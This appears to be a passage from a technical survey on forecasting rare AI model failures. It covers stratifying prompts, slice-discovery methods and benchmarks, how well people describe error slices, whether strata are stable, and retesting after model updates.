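A high failure rate among new prompts in a stratum doesn't show that the described feature causes the failures. The generator may write blunter requests than real users do, which would make all its prompts fail more often. If the same generator also writes matched prompts without the feature, comparing the two sets controls for this effect. For a stratum of requests in verse, a matched prompt could be the same request in prose.

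*UNMASK* (2026) uses a related test on text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns that might mislead a classifier and writes a small program to check any text for each pattern. After a statistical check, the method makes minimal edits to texts to find patterns whose removal changes the classifier's prediction. It was designed for shortcuts in tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so it provides no evidence about rare harmful answers. But the programs would be convenient rules for deciding which stratum a new prompt belongs to, because they run before the model answers.

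The comparison needs more prompts than the three-failure rule, because that rule treats the 0.2% rate as known from the main evaluation. With 150 members and 150 matched prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference between 4% and 0.2% only about 60% of the time, compared with about 95% with 300 of each.

A feature can predict failures without causing them. If people who write in verse also tend to ask for dangerous things, verse predicts failure as long as traffic stays the same. The prediction stops working when a new group of users starts sending harmless poems.

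### Generated prompts and real traffic

Generated prompts can confirm a weakness, but they can't show how common the affected inputs are in deployment. A generator asked for 150 requests in verse will write 150 whether one in a hundred real requests is in verse or one in a million. Generated prompts may also be textbook examples that fail more often than the untidy prompts real people send, so their failure rate shouldn't go straight into the weighted forecast.

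A developer can get both numbers from logged traffic. If a group makes up one in 1,000 prompts, the developer would have to sort about 150,000 logged prompts to find 150 members, but the model only has to answer those 150. Generated prompts are most useful when the logs contain too few members or the product has no traffic yet.

Some evidence suggests that weak groups carry over from one collection of prompts to another. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the capability each test question requires, then clusters the embedded descriptions into a tree, from broad capabilities to narrow ones. It identifies branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. To place a new prompt, the method moves down the tree, choosing the nearest cluster centre at each level. This fully determines which group a prompt belongs to, if the capability descriptions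 use only the prompt.

Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 10,000 WildChat prompts and applied it to prompts from two other collections, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena. They also applied a tree built from one maths benchmark to another with college-level problems. The models generally performed below the threshold on new prompts that fell in the weak branches, and a stricter threshold picked out prompts on which they did worse. These are ordinary weaknesses, such as losing a comparison with another model, and are common enough to measure without estimating the tail of a distribution.

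One of their findings shows a problem that testing on new prompts can't fix. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch about sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters preferred models that complied to models that refused. The group was real, but the score rewarded the wrong behaviour, so new prompts scored by similar voters would have shown the same apparent weakness.

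### Tests with planted weaknesses

Developers rarely know all of a model's real weaknesses, so researchers test discovery methods on models with planted ones. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark of this kind, SpotCheck. Its image models were trained to detect a square, with deliberately wrong training labels for one to three chosen groups of images. The models were right about 99% of the time outside these groups and almost never inside them.

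They also introduced PlaneSpot, which compresses a model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. The Domino researchers had found that clustering with the loss as an extra coordinate often misses slices. Confidence probably has more influence in PlaneSpot because it is one of only three coordinates.

The table shows the average share of planted groups that each method found, and the share of its reported groups that matched no planted group. Barlow is an earlier method based on decision trees. A planted group counted as found if the reported groups belonging to it covered at least 80% of it, or 50% for real photographs.

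| Method | Found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every method did much worse on real photographs despite the easier criterion. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate false discoveries there, because models trained on real images have weaknesses that nobody planted. The methods also found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a model had several, often because they merged separate ones into a single slice. Most were worse at finding narrowly defined groups. These results are from 2022, but the synthetic test was generous, because a group in which the model is almost always wrong is far easier to find than one in which it fails 4% of the time.

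Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, deliberately making some harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model's error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others. Their procedure confirmed six properties on held-out questions, and five of them involved the three-lookup chain. A developer who made each property a stratum would have split one cause into five overlapping groups.

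They then simulated weaker patterns with the same sample sizes. When the error rate was already 40%, a property that raised it by 15 percentage points passed only 9% of the time, and the rise had to be about 37 points for a property to pass 80% of the time. The 3.8-point gap in the 150-prompt example is easier to confirm because failures outside the suspected group are so rare and all 150 prompts come from inside it.

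### Can people read a slice correctly?

The new-prompt test depends on the description, which a person often writes. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people describe slices correctly. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience and gave each 12 slices from a model that detects objects in photographs. Domino produced a third of the slices, PlaneSpot produced another third, and the rest were random selections of the model's errors.

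For each slice, the participant looked at the top 20 photographs and wrote down a group they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then searched for up to 40 photographs that matched the description, and counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the hypothesis, out of 20 |
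|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Both methods did significantly better than random errors on the number of fitting photographs, but only Domino did on correctness. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, so the results are least informative about the rare groups that matter most for forecasting. The matching photographs came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, and some may have been in the slice itself, which would make the hypotheses look better than they would on new photographs.

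How well a description fitted the slice did not predict whether it was correct. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The algorithms look for errors, so a slice can contain the few photographs that the model gets wrong from a group it usually handles well. Plumb and colleagues give an example in which a model is right on about 90% of "zebras with people" and the method returns only the other 10%.

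Three participants examined each slice, and they also disagreed about what they saw. All three described the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A developer could treat three different descriptions as candidate strata and test each on new prompts, which is a small burden compared with choosing the wrong one.

### Teaching people where a model fails

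Descriptions of strata may help people who rely on a model as well as forecasters. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) found groups in an embedding space where people should change how much they rely on an AI system, then taught people a written rule for each group. According to Stringham and colleagues, this training made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI system's help, but not at answering MMLU questions with a language model.

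Stringham and colleagues suspected problems with both the descriptions and the measure of success. In their test of whether automatic methods recover known failure groups, the earlier study's method achieved at best a moderate match. They also pointed out that someone can correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer, so the combined accuracy of person and model can stay the same even when the teaching works.

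They therefore repeated the experiment with 20 people and asked them when they would rely on the model. Each participant judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions from the earlier study, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Because everyone was taught the descriptions, the study can't separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of seeing the questions twice.

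Accuracy at predicting failure rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. An automatic classifier that assigns prompts from a vague description could make the same mistake.

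Menon and Srivastava had 24 paid workers judge whether new texts belonged to an error-prone cluster. Workers who read a description of the cluster were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw examples from it. The texts from outside the cluster were chosen to resemble its members, so this is a fairly hard test of the description. The study doesn't show that the classifier failed on the texts workers placed in the cluster.

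### Do the same strata come back?

Strata that depend on a random seed or the choice of embedding model are a poor basis for a forecast. A developer can check this by learning the strata again with other seeds, other embeddings and random subsamples of the evaluation, then applying every version's membership rule to one common set of prompts. The usual measure of agreement between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index:

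(R − E)/(1 − E)

Here R is the ordinary Rand index and E is the value expected by chance.

The adjusted Rand index can stay high even when a rare stratum is lost. Suppose one run divides 10,000 prompts into ten groups of 990 and a dangerous group of 100. A second run finds the same ten large groups but scatters the dangerous prompts evenly among them. The index is 0.99, although the second run has lost the dangerous group. It is better to measure the overlap for each dangerous stratum separately, by dividing the number of prompts in both runs' versions of the stratum by the number in either version, and to compare the final forecasts.

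Strata based on few failures are unstable even when the method is sound. A random 80% subsample of the evaluation includes both failures from a two-failure cluster only 64% of the time, but it includes at least two failures from a four-failure cluster 97% of the time. A rule that requires two failures will therefore lose many real strata when the developer reruns it on subsamples.

The choice of embeddings also matters. Menon and Srivastava retrained a question classifier on examples written from their cluster descriptions. Accuracy rose from 58% to 68% with clusters from an older OpenAI embedding model, and to 79% with clusters from a newer one. They measured only the final accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much the clusters changed. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, two settings of Spotlight did almost equally well on average but found different kinds of planted groups. A single setting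 may therefore miss weaknesses that another would find.

Agreement between runs does not show that a stratum is real. Three chance failures on similar prompts will stay close together under any seed, and probably under most embeddings. ProbeLLM's checks on its clustering settings can't rule this out either, because every rerun used the same failures.

### After a model update

A stratum's membership rule usually still applies after a model update, since a prompt's wording, length and embedding don't depend on the model under test. If the rule uses the model's internal state, the developer has to learn it again. Either way, the developer has to measure the failure rate and the tail again, because the earlier measurements came from the old model.

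Most evidence on model updates concerns ordinary accuracy. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) tested several prompts across updates to commercial models and found that accuracy fell in 58.8% of prompt-model combinations. Accuracy changed unevenly across slices of the data, so a steady overall score could hide a decline in one slice. The models are old, but the same problem can occur with any update that changes some behaviours more than others.

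Muse and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that slices are the right unit for checking updates, because single tests are too erratic and the overall score is too coarse. They want slices in which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Strata for rare failures don't meet this condition. If a stratum has a 4% failure rate, ten test prompts from it would all pass about two times in three, so a developer would learn very little from them.

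People can also retrain a model to remove a stratum. Menon and Srivastava added 1,000 examples generated from descriptions of a classifier's failure clusters to its training data. The median error rate in its worst clusters fell from 100% to zero on one dataset and from 73% to 28% on another. Examples generated without the descriptions reduced it almost as much, to 3% and 31%. They measured these error rates on the same data they had used to find the clusters, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing clusters whose error rates were high partly by chance. Plumb and colleagues warn that fixing one weakness often makes a model worse on others.

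A developer could keep a fixed set of prompts from each stratum and run it on every new version of the model, along with a new random sample to look for strata that the update created. Confirming that a stratum's failure rate has fallen from 4% to 1% takes about 420 prompts on each version. Once those prompts are in the training data, the developer needs new ones for the next check.
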